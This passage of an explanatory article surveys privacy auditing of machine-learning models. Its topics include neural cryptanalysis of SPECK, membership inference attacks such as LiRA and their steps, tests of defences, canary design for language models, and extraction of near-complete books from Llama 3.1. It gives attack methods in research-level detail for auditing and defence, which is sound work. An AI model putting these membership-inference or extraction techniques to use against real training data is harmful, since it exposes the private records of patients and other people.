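| 6 | 75.8% | 78.8% | 78.8% | 79.5% |
| 7 | 59.1% | 61.6% | 60.3% | 62.4% |
| 8 | 51.2% | 51.4% | – | 51.9% |

The difference table was a very strong baseline in 2019, on a cipher that many people had already analysed. At seven rounds its advantage was 0.18, while the network's was 0.23. Anyone who took the table's advantage as the size of the leak would have missed at least a fifth of it.

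The table did worse than the network mainly because it used only the difference between two ciphertexts, while the network received the ciphertexts themselves. No distinguisher given only the difference can beat a table with the correct probabilities (Gohr calculated them under a standard simplifying assumption about how the rounds combine). When Benamira and colleagues trained networks on the differences alone, accuracy fell to 90.6%, 75.4% and 58.3% at five, six and seven rounds, slightly below the table each time. The drop at seven rounds was 3.3 percentage points. The missing ciphertexts account for 2.5 of them, the gap between the full network and the table, and the network's failure to learn the differences perfectly accounts for the other 0.8.

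Gohr had also found evidence that the network used more than differences. Benamira and colleagues recount an experiment in which he XORed both ciphertexts of a related pair with the same random string, which leaves their difference unchanged but scrambles everything else. The five-round network distinguished the original pairs from the scrambled ones 70.7% of the time, although it had never been trained on that task.

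Bao and colleagues identified the extra information. XORing the two halves of a SPECK ciphertext cancels the last round's key and reveals half of the cipher's internal state one round earlier. That half of the state is one of the two numbers that the last round adds together. Knowing it makes some of the differences in the table impossible and others twice as likely. The table averages over all values of that number, so it can't reflect this effect.

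Benamira and colleagues had instead written a program that undoes the last round for every possible value of the relevant key bits, looks up the resulting differences in a table, and averages the probabilities. It matched the network at five and six rounds but not at seven. At five rounds, the two gave the same answer for 97.6% of pairs, which suggests that they detect much the same pattern.

The network falls further behind Bao's distinguisher as the leak gets weaker. It achieved 98% of that distinguisher's advantage at five rounds, 93% at seven and roughly 70% at eight. Bao's figures are only lower bounds on what the best possible distinguisher would achieve.

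None of this contradicts the null result of Dani and colleagues on SPECK, because their networks received single ciphertexts without the initialisation vectors, whereas Gohr's received two ciphertexts of messages with a known relationship. Dani and colleagues' task was impossible, although they describe it only as "fundamentally more challenging" than Gohr's.

### When training doesn't find the pattern

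Gohr found that ordinary training failed at eight rounds, but he succeeded by training in stages, first on an easier version of the problem and then on the real one. Bao and colleagues later reached the same accuracy with fewer resources. They took a network trained on the seven-round task, froze the layers that extract patterns from the ciphertexts, and retrained only the layers that turn those patterns into an answer. Their final stage used the ordinary training settings and no extra samples. A network of this type can therefore represent a working eight-round distinguisher, and the available data are enough to find one, but training from scratch doesn't find it. An auditor who trained only from scratch would have reported a null result at eight rounds despite the leak.

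Gohr also mentions that naive machine learning fails or struggles badly on a much simpler problem, calculating the parity of a 64-bit number. Suppose one source produces random 64-bit strings with an even number of ones, and another produces strings with an odd number. The TV is 1, and a one-line program that counts the ones is always right. But any 63 of the bits are completely random under both sources. A network that uses only some of the bits does no better than one that uses none, so training has no small improvements to build on.

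The type of learner matters too. Benamira and colleagues replaced the network with gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the answers of many small trees. The trees were right only 76.3% of the time on the raw five-round ciphertexts, but 92.4% of the time when given 64 numbers that Gohr's network computes internally from the same ciphertexts. The raw ciphertexts therefore contained the information the trees needed. An audit that used only trees on the raw data would have measured an advantage of 0.53, even though a distinguisher with an advantage of 0.86 already existed.

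Using a bigger network may not help a classifier find leakage it has missed. *SoK: 5 Years of Neural Differential Cryptanalysis* (Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, 2024) describes work by Bacuieti and colleagues, who compared versions of Gohr's network with one and ten main blocks of layers and found no significant difference in accuracy at seven or eight rounds of encryption. If an auditor enlarges a network and its score stays the same, the classifier may still be missing leakage for some reason other than its size.

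### More data, lower accuracy

An attacker may have several related pairs to work with. Additional pairs cannot lower the best possible accuracy, but a trained network can become less accurate when it receives more of them. Zhang, Wang and Wang, in *Improving Differential-Neural Cryptanalysis*, collected results for seven-round SPECK from several groups. A network by Chen and colleagues scored 70.7% when it received eight pairs at a time and 66.9% when it received 16.

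Having fewer training examples probably lowered the score, but it can't be the main reason the score was so low. The training data had ten million pairs in total, so grouping them in sixteens left 625,000 examples, half as many as grouping them in eights. With the same number of 16-pair examples, Zhang, Wang and Wang got 87.6%, about 21 percentage points higher, by changing the network and how it was trained. Using 16 times as many examples, ten million, raised their accuracy only to 89.6%.

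In *An Assessment of Differential-Neural Distinguishers*, Gohr, Leander and Neumann (2022) scored each of the 16 pairs separately and combined the scores, reaching 88.3% accuracy. They concluded that the improvements other researchers had claimed from showing a network several pairs together were at most marginal.

More data made a larger difference where the leak was fainter. At eight rounds, again with 16 pairs per example, Zhang, Wang and Wang raised accuracy from 55.7% with 625,000 training examples to 58.5% with ten million. They also trained the first nine-round distinguisher for this cipher, in stages, and it scored about 50.5%. That is clearly better than guessing, because with their million test examples, chance typically shifts accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points. With the 20,000 test examples that Kim and colleagues used for their ciphers, the same network would have looked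 like it was guessing.

Even unlimited training data doesn't guarantee much higher accuracy. HKHLR's *Exploring Future Directions of Machine Learning-Based Cryptanalysis* describes a 2025 project at the Technical University of Darmstadt in which researchers generated fresh ciphertexts throughout training instead of reusing a fixed set. Training became more stable, but accuracy improved only marginally. The researchers also tried starting training on ciphertexts filtered to make the task easier. Early results at nine rounds were promising, but the advantage disappeared when they switched to unfiltered data.

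The full cipher has 22 rounds, far more than nine, but the TV doesn't have to shrink with each round. Suppose an adversary gets four pairs of ciphertexts from the full cipher, all encrypted under one unknown key. A program with unlimited computing power could try all 2^64 keys and check whether any of them decrypts all four pairs to messages with the expected difference. The correct key always does so for related pairs, while the chance that any key does so for random pairs is only about one in 2^64. The TV is therefore almost exactly 1, and the cipher is protected by the amount of computation the search requires. For a cipher with a key of 128 bits or more, nobody could carry out such a search, and improving the network or its training wouldn't make up for that.

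### Membership attacks that lost to a simple rule

Neural attacks on AI models have also missed leaks that were easy to find. In a common membership attack, a neural network takes a record's correct label and the probabilities a model assigns to each possible label, and predicts whether the record was in the model's training data. Two groups had tested their own defences with such attacks, which did little better than chance. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (Song and Mittal, 2020) found leaks in models with the same defences by comparing a single number, such as the model's confidence in the correct label, with a threshold.

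| Defence | Data | Original neural attacks | Best simple attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial regularisation | Shopping records | 51.6% | 59.5% |
| Adversarial regularisation | Hospital discharge records | 51.0% | 58.6% |
| MemGuard | Location check-ins | 50.1% | 69.1% |
| MemGuard | Hospital discharge records | 50.3% | 74.2% |

The 74.2% in the last row comes from the simplest attack of all, which calls a record a member if the model labels it correctly. It works because models are usually more accurate on their training data than on new data. With equal numbers of members and non-members,

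accuracy of the attack = ½ + ½ × (accuracy on training data − accuracy on new data)

so the attack's advantage is exactly the gap between the model's two accuracies. The model of hospital discharge records was right about 99.95% of its training records and 51.77% of new ones. That gives an advantage of 0.48 and an accuracy of 74.1%, almost exactly what Song and Mittal measured. The best of the six original neural attacks had an advantage of 0.006.

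MemGuard couldn't have stopped this attack. It adds noise to the model's probabilities to mislead an attacker's neural network, but by design it never changes which label is most probable. Anyone who knew the model's accuracy on its training records and on new ones could have calculated the leak without running an attack.

Song and Mittal suggest that the neural attacks may have failed because their settings, such as the number of layers or the size of the training steps, were poorly chosen. For MemGuard, a more specific reason is that four of the six original attacks were designed without taking the defence into account. MemGuard and adversarial regularisation, which trains the model to fool an attack classifier, both reduced leakage, but by much less than the neural attacks had suggested. On the hospital discharge records, for example, MemGuard lowered the best attack's accuracy from 79.4%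 to 74.2%. Adversarial regularisation was no better than stopping training early. On the shopping records, the best simple attack reached 59.5% accuracy with the defence and 59.2% with early stopping.

Neural attacks are sometimes stronger than simple ones. On two undefended models, they did slightly better, with 67.6% against 67.1% on shopping records and 81.1% against 78.1% on location check-ins. Song and Mittal therefore recommend running simple attacks in addition to neural ones. Adding the simple attacks takes an auditor little extra work, and the auditor can use the highest valid lower bound on leakage after correcting for having tried several attacks.

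A weak attack can also mislead an auditor about which inputs matter. Nasr and colleagues had reported that an attacker with access to an image classifier's internals could identify members 74.3% of the time, compared with 67.7% for a neural attack that used only the outputs. Song and Mittal reached 73.7% using outputs alone, so most of the apparent protection from withholding the internals was due to the weakness of the earlier output-only attack. On the shopping records, access to the internals made a larger difference, with 73.4% against 67.1%.

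### What black-box tests can't establish

An auditor who avoids all of these mistakes would still face limits that apply to every black-box test, in which the tester chooses a program's inputs and sees its outputs but can't rely on its code. Suppose the All or Nothing program publishes the whole dataset once in a million runs, on average. Its ε is infinite, but a tester who runs it 10,000 times has a 99% chance of never seeing the dataset published.

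Allowing a small δ doesn't make the test much easier. To check that such an accident happens no more than once in a million runs, the tester needs on the order of a million runs. With a large language model, each run requires retraining the model.

In *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, Gilbert and McMillan (2018) proved lower bounds on how many times a tester must run a program to check whether it is differentially private. For the privacy parameters people normally consider reasonable, the number of runs is infeasible, even if the tester also has a description of the program that may be false. They also showed that if a tester can verify a guarantee efficiently, an attacker can efficiently break it, meaning that there are two databases the attacker can tell apart. Roughly speaking, a quick test can rule out only leaks large enough to show up quickly, so the guarantee it verifies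 must allow smaller ones. The tester must therefore either accept a weak guarantee or get more access or information from the program's owner.

A second limit concerns computing power. Ordinary differential privacy covers every possible test of a program's output, however long the test takes. Mironov, Pandey and colleagues (2009), in *Computational Differential Privacy*, defined versions that cover only efficient tests. In one of them, a program M satisfies the definition if, for all training sets D and D′ that differ in one record and every efficient test A,

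Pr[A(M(D)) = 1] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(M(D′)) = 1] + a negligible amount

They proposed this weaker standard because it can allow more accurate answers. For example, their protocol for estimating the distance between two vectors is much more accurate than the ordinary differentially private protocol they compare it with.

Private training on a real computer may meet only the computational standard. The proof of privacy assumes truly random noise, but software commonly produces its noise with a pseudorandom generator that starts from a short seed. As with the pseudorandom strings in the first section, an adversary who could try every seed would win almost every time, because changing one of the hospital's letters gives an almost entirely different set of possible models. The statistical guarantee therefore fails almost completely, but if the generator is secure, every efficient test of the finished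 model will give results as if the guarantee held.

This gap doesn't harm the patients while the seed stays secret, but anyone who obtains the seed can reproduce the noise and subtract it. The auditor can't learn from a null result whether anyone has the seed. More generally, results from cryptography imply that some hidden behaviours of AI models can go undetected by every efficient test.

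## How can a low average success rate hide a complete leak of one record?

An attack's success rate is usually an average over many people's records. Suppose two attacks on the hospital's model are both right 50.05% of the time. One has a 50.05% chance of being right about each patient, which makes it nearly useless. The other identifies one patient in 1,000 with certainty and guesses blindly about everyone else, so it also averages 50.05%. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) uses a pair of attacks like this to argue against judging privacy by accuracy.

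An attack can have a low average success rate even when some of the people in the average have no protection at all. Differential privacy, by contrast, limits the leakage of every record. *The Pitfalls of Average-Case Differential Privacy* (Steinke and Ullman, 2020) explains that this limit holds even against an adversary who knows the whole dataset except one bit about one person.

### A mechanism that exposes one person

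*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) takes this to the extreme with a "defence" called name and shame. It announces whether one fixed person's record is in the training data and reveals nothing else. An attacker who wants to know whether that record is in the data is therefore always right. (Keinan's program of the same name exposes a random person instead.)

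Now evaluate the mechanism in the usual way. Take 50,000 records, put a random half into the training data, and attack all of them. The attacker learns nothing about 49,999 records, so any attack flags members and non-members among them at the same rate. Only the one remaining record can make a difference. Averaged over many random splits, this gives

TPR ≤ FPR + 1/|D|

where |D| is the number of records in the evaluation, members and non-members together. For 50,000 records, 1/|D| is 0.00002.

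| Best possible attack | All 50,000 records | The exposed person |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage | 0.00002 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 50.001% | 100% |
| TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | 0.102% | 100% |

With 50,000 guesses, chance alone typically shifts the accuracy by about 0.22 percentage points, more than 200 times the effect of this leak. With a million records, the average advantage would shrink to one in a million, but the exposed person would be no safer.

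### Why reporting moved away from accuracy

One of the simplest membership attacks guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's loss on it is low. Carlini and colleagues tried this attack on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. It was right about 60% of the time but couldn't reliably identify members. Only 48% of its strongest candidates, the 1% of images with the lowest loss, were in the training data. The attack was much better at identifying non-members, since none of the 1% of images with the highest loss had been used in training.

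The trouble is that some images are easy. A clear photograph of a ship may have a low loss whether or not the model was trained on it. The likelihood-ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues, LiRA, therefore judges each record by its own standard:

1. Train many "shadow" models that resemble the target model, half of them with the record and half without it.
2. Take each shadow model's confidence p in the record's correct label and convert it to ln(p/(1 − p)), which gives scores that roughly follow a bell curve.
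3. Fit one normal distribution to the scores from models trained with the record, and another to the scores from models trained without it.
4. Calculate the target model's score on the record and compare how likely it is under the two distributions. The higher the ratio, the stronger the evidence of membership.

If the two likelihoods were exact and used everything the attacker sees, no other test with the same false positive rate could have a higher true positive rate. LiRA only approximates that test because it reduces a model to a score and assumes normal distributions, so a better attack may exist.

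Carlini and colleagues compared it with earlier attacks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes:

| Attack | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low loss (Yeom) | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Song and Mittal | 59.5% | 0.1% | 77.3% | 1.4% |
| Long | 53.5% | 2.2% | 54.5% | 4.7% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

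Long's attack has the lowest accuracy because it makes confident guesses only about unusual records. It still finds more members at a low false positive rate than the two attacks above it.

False positives matter because members are usually rare. Suppose 25,000 of a region's million residents have letters in the hospital's training data. An attack with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 40% would correctly flag 15,000 people and wrongly flag 390,000, so under 4% of the people it flagged would be members. With LiRA's rates on CIFAR-10, an attack would flag 2,100 members and 975 non-members, so 68% of the people it flagged would be members. Carlini and colleagues recommended reporting the TPR at a fixed, very low FPR. Many researchers have since done so, and *ImpMIA* (2025) again argues for it.

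### The average that remained

A TPR of 8.4% is a share of all members, so it could mean that every member has an 8.4% chance of exposure, or that 8.4% of them are always exposed and the rest never are. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* that when an evaluator applies one threshold to the pooled scores of many records, the resulting TPR and FPR are exactly the averages of the individual records' rates.

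Aerni and colleagues measured how much this average can hide. They had 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. They used 64 as shadow models and attacked the others. Pooled over all images, LiRA's TPR was about 4% at an FPR of 0.1%. When they calculated the rates for each image separately, with its own threshold, the TPR for the most exposed image was 99.9%. The most exposed images were odd, such as people labelled "truck", a boat on land and a bird on a car.

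These individual rates are averages too, because the rest of the training data changes from model to model. In *Lost in the Averages*, Guépin, Krco and colleagues (2024) report that a record's risk depends heavily on the dataset it is in, and that averaging across datasets makes many high-risk records look low-risk. They recommend keeping the dataset fixed and varying only the model's random starting weights. An auditor assessing the letters the hospital actually used needs this kind of test.

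### Five defences, tested on the most exposed records

Measuring a single record's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% takes thousands of models, which is impractical for most defences. Aerni and colleagues instead used 500 canaries and 64 models per defence. Each canary went into a random half of the models, while the other 49,500 images went into all of them. Each model then served once as the target, with the other 63 as shadow models. That gives 32,000 guesses, half of them about non-members, so an FPR of 0.1% means 16 false positives.

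The measured TPR depends heavily on the choice of canaries. In the experiment with 20,000 models, 500 random images would have given a TPR near 4%. Even the 500 most exposed images gave only 63%, because exposure drops quickly after the first few. But 500 images with random wrong labels gave a TPR close to that of the most exposed image. A random wrong label can't be predicted from other examples, so a model has to memorise it.

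Aerni and colleagues adapted the canaries, and where necessary the attack, to each of five defences:

- HAMP randomises the model's stated confidence but keeps its ranking of the labels. The adapted attack ignores confidence and checks whether the model labels 18 shifted or flipped copies of an image correctly.
- RelaxLoss stops training from pushing the loss too low. Wrong labels and ordinary LiRA were enough.
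- SELENA trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data. A final model then learns each image only from those that never saw it.
- Self-supervised learning trains most of the network without labels, so wrong labels make poor canaries. The researchers used images from a different collection and attacked the unlabelled stage directly. They tested two versions, SimCLR and MoCo.
- Data-free distillation (DFKD) trains the final model only on synthetic images. Wrong labels and ordinary LiRA worked here too.

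SELENA's designers had proved that its 25 models reveal nothing about an image if the attacker asks only about that image, but the proof doesn't cover similar images. If a mislabelled image has a near-duplicate in the data, models trained on the mislabelled image help to label the near-duplicate, and the wrong label can reach the final model. The TPR was 13.8% for mislabelled canaries alone and 52.7% for mislabelled canaries with near-duplicates. The near-duplicate was in the training data only half the time. When Aerni and colleagues always included it, the TPR rose to 99.7%.

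Where possible, the defences were tuned to give the most privacy while keeping at least 88% accuracy on new images. The last two columns give the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%, first for ordinary LiRA on random images and then for the adapted test on canaries.

| Training method | Accuracy on new images | Random images | Canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | 88.3% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.9% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
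| SELENA | 93.1% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| Self-supervised, SimCLR | 88.2% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| Self-supervised, MoCo | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| DFKD | 92.4% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, very high accuracy | 91.9% | 4.8% | 63.2% |
| No defence | 94.5% | 13.4% | 100% |

The adapted test found 7 to 56 times as much leakage from the five defences. For RelaxLoss, SELENA and DFKD, the attack stayed the same, so the whole increase comes from the choice of records. For MoCo, the new attack raised the TPR on random images from 2.0% to 23.6%, and the canaries raised it to 65.0%. The self-supervised figures assume an attacker who can see inside the network, which an outsider usually can't.

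DP-SGD is the standard method of private training. Aerni and colleagues used up-to-date versions and set the noise so low that the formal guarantee became meaningless. The medium-accuracy version had an ε above 3,000, and the high-accuracy version had an ε above 100 million. Yet the medium-accuracy version leaked about a tenth as much as HAMP, the best of the five defences, at about the same accuracy.

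DP-SGD lost this lead when Aerni and colleagues pushed its accuracy to almost 92%. It then leaked more than SELENA and was less accurate. They suspect that no method can be this accurate on CIFAR-10 and still protect the most unusual images, since a model may have to memorise rare examples to classify similar ones correctly.

The 2.7% for DP-SGD is only a lower bound. Aerni and colleagues knew of no attack designed for DP-SGD that beats LiRA when the attacker sees only the finished model, but with an ε in the thousands, the privacy guarantee is too weak to rule one out.

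### What later studies found

Hospital data show the same pattern. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) found that aggregate measures can severely underestimate the risk to individual patients. According to Nature Asia's summary (2026), the study used seven large datasets of medical images, heart recordings and health records, and attacks on the most exposed patients made almost no errors. Patients from under-represented groups, such as those with rare diseases, were disproportionately exposed, and larger models exposed more patients. The researchers want developers to assess the risk to each patient before releasing a model, according to their university, TUM (2026).

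*Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) reports that training on a patient's old records also shifts a model's predictions on that patient's future records, even when the patient's health has changed. A model that identifies the patient instead of the disease could misdiagnose them, even without an attacker.

Finding the exposed records is harder than showing that they exist. Jebreel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, repeated LiRA with different random choices in training. At very low false positive rates, it flagged quite different records from run to run, although their rankings by risk were steadier. They also found that measures against overfitting, together with pretraining on other images, cut LiRA's TPR on CIFAR-10 from 10.3% to 0.5%. But that TPR is an average over the dataset, so it doesn't show how exposed the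 most vulnerable record still is. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) offers a first filter for high-risk records that needs little compute, and describes auditing the privacy of individual records as an open challenge.

Even if an auditor finds the exposed records, deleting them may not solve the problem. Earlier research found that removing the most exposed records can make others more exposed, which researchers call the privacy onion effect. The effect isn't always serious. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) looked for it after applying a filtering defence to models trained with DP-SGD on handwritten digits, and even the most exposed ordinary image leaked far less than the original canary had.

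Jälkö and colleagues raise a different concern, that common practice can exaggerate risk. Evaluators usually draw all their shadow models' training sets from one fixed pool of records. Because the sets overlap, the models vary less than models trained on fresh data would, and the scores of models trained with and without a record look easier to tell apart. If each set contains half the pool, the variance from the choice of data is only about half what it would be with fresh data. Using this lower variance is an error if the attacker knows only the general population, but the adversary in differential privacy already knows all the other records and faces even less variation.

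### When an average is the right measure

The average success rate is the right measure for some questions. If the hospital wants to know how many patients an attacker could expose by testing everybody, a TPR of 4% on 25,000 members means about 1,000 patients. The average is also much easier to measure precisely, because every record contributes guesses. Jälkö and colleagues accept it as a measure of how much a training method leaks about people on average, but warn against using it for the worst case.

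Applying a single threshold to every record can produce very different false positive rates across records, which can distort comparisons between training methods. Jälkö and colleagues correct this by rescaling each record's scores so that its non-member scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With 64 shadow models, the corrected average was close to a reference value based on 4,096 models, while the uncorrected average was too high.

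The most exposed record's advantage can't be below the average, so a high average means that record is exposed too, but a low average doesn't show that it is safe. Ranking training methods by their average leakage can also put them in the wrong order for protecting that record. Of the five defences, DFKD had the lowest average leakage but the second-highest leakage on canaries, so a hospital that chose by the average would have picked one of the worst options for its most unusual patients.

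## What have these tests shown about secrets held by language models?

Large language models are too expensive to retrain many times for a test. Their developers also usually train them on each text only about once, so most texts affect the model only slightly. Early membership inference tests on these models found very little leakage. Later tests found more, mainly because researchers used stronger attacks or chose better records to test.

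### Five cheap attacks that barely beat guessing

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) attacked Pythia, a family of public language models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. Pythia's training data, the Pile, is also public and has a separate test portion, so they could draw members and non-members from the same kinds of source.

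All five of their attacks use the probabilities that a model assigns to a text's tokens, which are words or word fragments. The simplest uses the loss. Others adjust the loss for how hard the text is to predict, for example by subtracting another model's loss on it. None of the five involves training a new model.

They reported the results as AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC minus ½ is the attack's advantage averaged over all false positive rates, so an AUC of 0.6 means an advantage of at least 0.1 at some threshold. For the version with 12 billion weights, trained on data without duplicates, the AUCs were:

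| Source of the texts | Loss alone | Best of the five attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.579 |
| Web pages | 0.516 | 0.582 |
| Medical papers | 0.506 | 0.559 |
| Scientific preprints | 0.527 | 0.555 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.485 | 0.512 |
| Hacker News discussions | 0.518 | 0.565 |
| GitHub code | 0.678 | 0.690 |
| Whole collection | 0.513 | 0.558 |

Even the result for code may reflect little leakage from the model. *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) reports another comparison on code, in which a blind attack that never queried the model reached an AUC of 0.79, against 0.85 for the best attack that did. At a low false positive rate, however, the attack that queried the model found over half of the members, while the blind attack found none.

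Scores also depend on how the evaluator picks the non-members. According to Brave's *Membership Privacy Risks in LLMs*, the context-aware attack raised the true positive rate on preprints from 20.11% to 32.00%, at a false positive rate of 1%. One of the original paper's tables has no true positive rate above 4.00% for preprints. Most of this gap is probably because the benchmark has several versions, which differ in how much wording non-members may share with members.

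Duan and colleagues found that non-members, the texts a model was not trained on, often share wording with the training data. In an average non-member from Wikipedia, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences also occur in the training data. They also found that attacks work better on models trained on the same data several times. They attribute the attacks' weak results to large training sets, few passes through the data and this overlap in wording, and write that the models seem not to have memorised the texts they were trained on.

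The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that five attacks that need little compute could hardly distinguish typical documents in the training data (members) from those outside it (non-members). Duan and colleagues left out LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack, because it requires many extra models. A verdict of "non-member" can also mean little, because when they changed a few tokens in a member, the attacks classified it as a non-member, often more confidently than they did real non-members. A patient's letter with one word changed reveals just as much about the patient, but these attacks may no longer recognise it.

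### Four thousand models for a stronger attack

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran LiRA at a scale nobody had tried before in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, to find out whether the attacks were too weak or there was little to find. They trained more than 4,000 language models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights, on public web text. Each model was trained on a random half of a pool of texts, so members and non-members differed only by chance. Each attack used 128 reference models, another name for LiRA's shadow models.

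They trained each target model with one pass through the data and the usual ratio of data to weights:

| Weights (millions) | 10 | 85 | 140 | 302 | 489 | 604 | 1,018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.592 | 0.699 | 0.683 | 0.689 | 0.547 | 0.654 | 0.553 |

A strong enough attack can detect membership leakage in language models trained in the normal way. An AUC of 0.699 implies an advantage of at least 0.199. But the attack never reached an AUC of 0.7 under these conditions, and on the largest model it did little better than guessing. Hayes and colleagues had expected similar results at every model size and have no firm explanation for why the results rose and fell across sizes. When they kept the amount of training data fixed, larger models consistently leaked more.

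The attack worked better when models were trained on the same data more than once. Against a model with 44 million weights, its AUC was 0.620 after one pass through the data and 0.744 after two passes through half of it. Against a model with 140 million weights, the AUC rose from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten passes. If the hospital trained its model on the same letters ten times, the results for single-pass training would offer little reassurance.

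Hayes and colleagues describe their figures as an upper bound on what weaker attacks could achieve. The figures are a useful benchmark, but a stronger attack could exceed them, as is also true of LiRA's results on image classifiers. Doubling the number of reference models from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by just 0.2%, but this shows only that this particular attack had little to gain from more models.

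The experiment can't show how much the 12-billion-weight Pythia model leaks either, because nobody trained 128 copies of it. Some attacks take less computation and need only a few reference models, but *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) still describes retraining as the main obstacle to using such attacks in routine audits.

### How the choice of canary changes the result

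Developers often test a language model for memorisation by planting canaries made of random tokens in its training data, and they have reported that their models memorise little. But other researchers have extracted training text from large models. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that these results differ because people who extract text look for whatever the model memorised best, whereas random canaries may be hard to memorise.

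They tested this by changing the canaries and keeping the attack simple. Each canary was a short text followed by a secret, usually a single token, and the attack only compared the model's loss with a threshold. They fine-tuned existing models (trained them further on a smaller dataset). On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small public model, the attack had a true positive rate of 4.2% with random secrets and 49.6% with their best canaries, at a false positive rate of 1%.

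The difference was even larger on a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on restaurant descriptions. Random canaries gave a TPR of 0.4% at an FPR of 1%, which is worse than guessing. Canaries ending in a token that appeared nowhere else in training gave 40.8%.

Panda and colleagues then audited models trained with differential privacy at a proven ε of 4. They used the one-run method of Steinke and colleagues with 1,000 canaries, half of them in the training data. Averaged over four training setups, the lower bounds on ε were:

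| Secret at the end of the canary | At 95% confidence | At 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random token | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Token the original model finds unlikely | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Rare token | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Rare pair of tokens | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| New token | 0.97 | 0.77 |

At 99% confidence, random canaries gave a bound of zero in all four setups. An auditor who used only those would have had a valid result but no evidence of a leak, even though the same training procedures leaked measurably more about other records. The new tokens measure something close to the worst case, because ordinary letters don't contain tokens that the model has never seen.

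Other details of the audit affected the bound as much. With the same proven ε of 4, the bound was 0.84 when the model was trained on each canary about 100 times and zero when it was trained on each about once. The bound also fell from 0.84 to zero when training and scoring covered the whole canary instead of just the secret. With 100 guesses, the method couldn't have returned a bound above 2.99 at 99% confidence even if every guess had been right.

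The best canary for one kind of training can be a poor choice for another. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 on about 466,000 emails from the energy company Enron. They used LoRA, which reduces computation by training only a small set of added weights. A model trained this way can store only a limited amount of new information and memorises random strings badly.

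Mitchell and colleagues used canaries that a version of Gemma had written as emails at a raised temperature, which makes its word choice more random. These emails are odd enough to stand out but still resemble text the model can learn. To compare them with older canaries, the researchers trained a version of Gemma with 1 billion weights on data in which each canary appeared once. They used DP-SGD with so little noise that its formal privacy guarantee was meaningless.

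Mitchell and colleagues considered leakage worrying if the attack did better than a true positive rate of 75% at a false positive rate of 25%, which corresponds to an ε of ln 3, or about 1.1. Only the generated emails showed worrying leakage, so an auditor using any of the five older types of canary, including rare pairs like those that had worked well for Panda and colleagues, would have found none. Mitchell and colleagues chose the best threshold after seeing the scores, so their leakage figures are estimates and may be somewhat too high, but this applies to every type of canary they compared.

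### Auditing the text a model writes

The hospital might keep its model private and publish only artificial letters that the model wrote. An auditor then has to test the letters, because an outsider would never have access to the model.

Mitchell and colleagues ran both kinds of audit on a Gemma model with 12 billion weights. They put 3,000 canaries into its training data, ten copies of each, and kept another 3,000 out. In the model audit, they checked how much fine-tuning had raised the probability the model assigned to each canary. For the data audit, they used the model to generate 100,000 emails and fine-tuned a second model only on those emails. If the second model assigned higher probabilities to the planted canaries than to the others, information about them must have passed through the generated text.

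An older method looks for the same information by counting which tokens follow each other in the generated emails. At an FPR of 1%, where guessing would give a TPR of 1%, the two data audits compare as follows:

| Type of canary | TPR, counting token pairs | TPR, second model |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Real Enron emails | 1.4% | 12.3% |
| Real opening, generated ending | 1.8% | 17.2% |
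| Generated, temperature 0.8 | 1.2% | 17.2% |
| Generated, temperature 2.0 | 1.5% | 32.7% |
| Generated, temperature 3.0 | 1.5% | 24.3% |

The second model detected clear traces of the canaries in text from the same source as the emails. Someone who had only counted token pairs could easily have concluded that the emails were safe to publish.

Withholding the model still made the canaries harder to detect. The model audit could separate the most unusual generated canaries perfectly, while the best data audit found about a third of them at an FPR of 1%. With three copies of each canary instead of ten, the best data audit had a TPR of only 2.8%. That could mean that little information reached the emails, or that the second model was too weak to detect it. Mitchell and colleagues always used 100,000 emails, so they can't say how much more a larger collection would reveal.

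### Whole books

Extraction gives the most direct evidence of memorisation, and some models have reproduced almost entire books.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model that anyone can download, had memorised some books almost completely. The researchers recovered a near-exact copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), members of the same team note that the copy covers all 304 pages and that such models had memorised much more text from books than people had realised.

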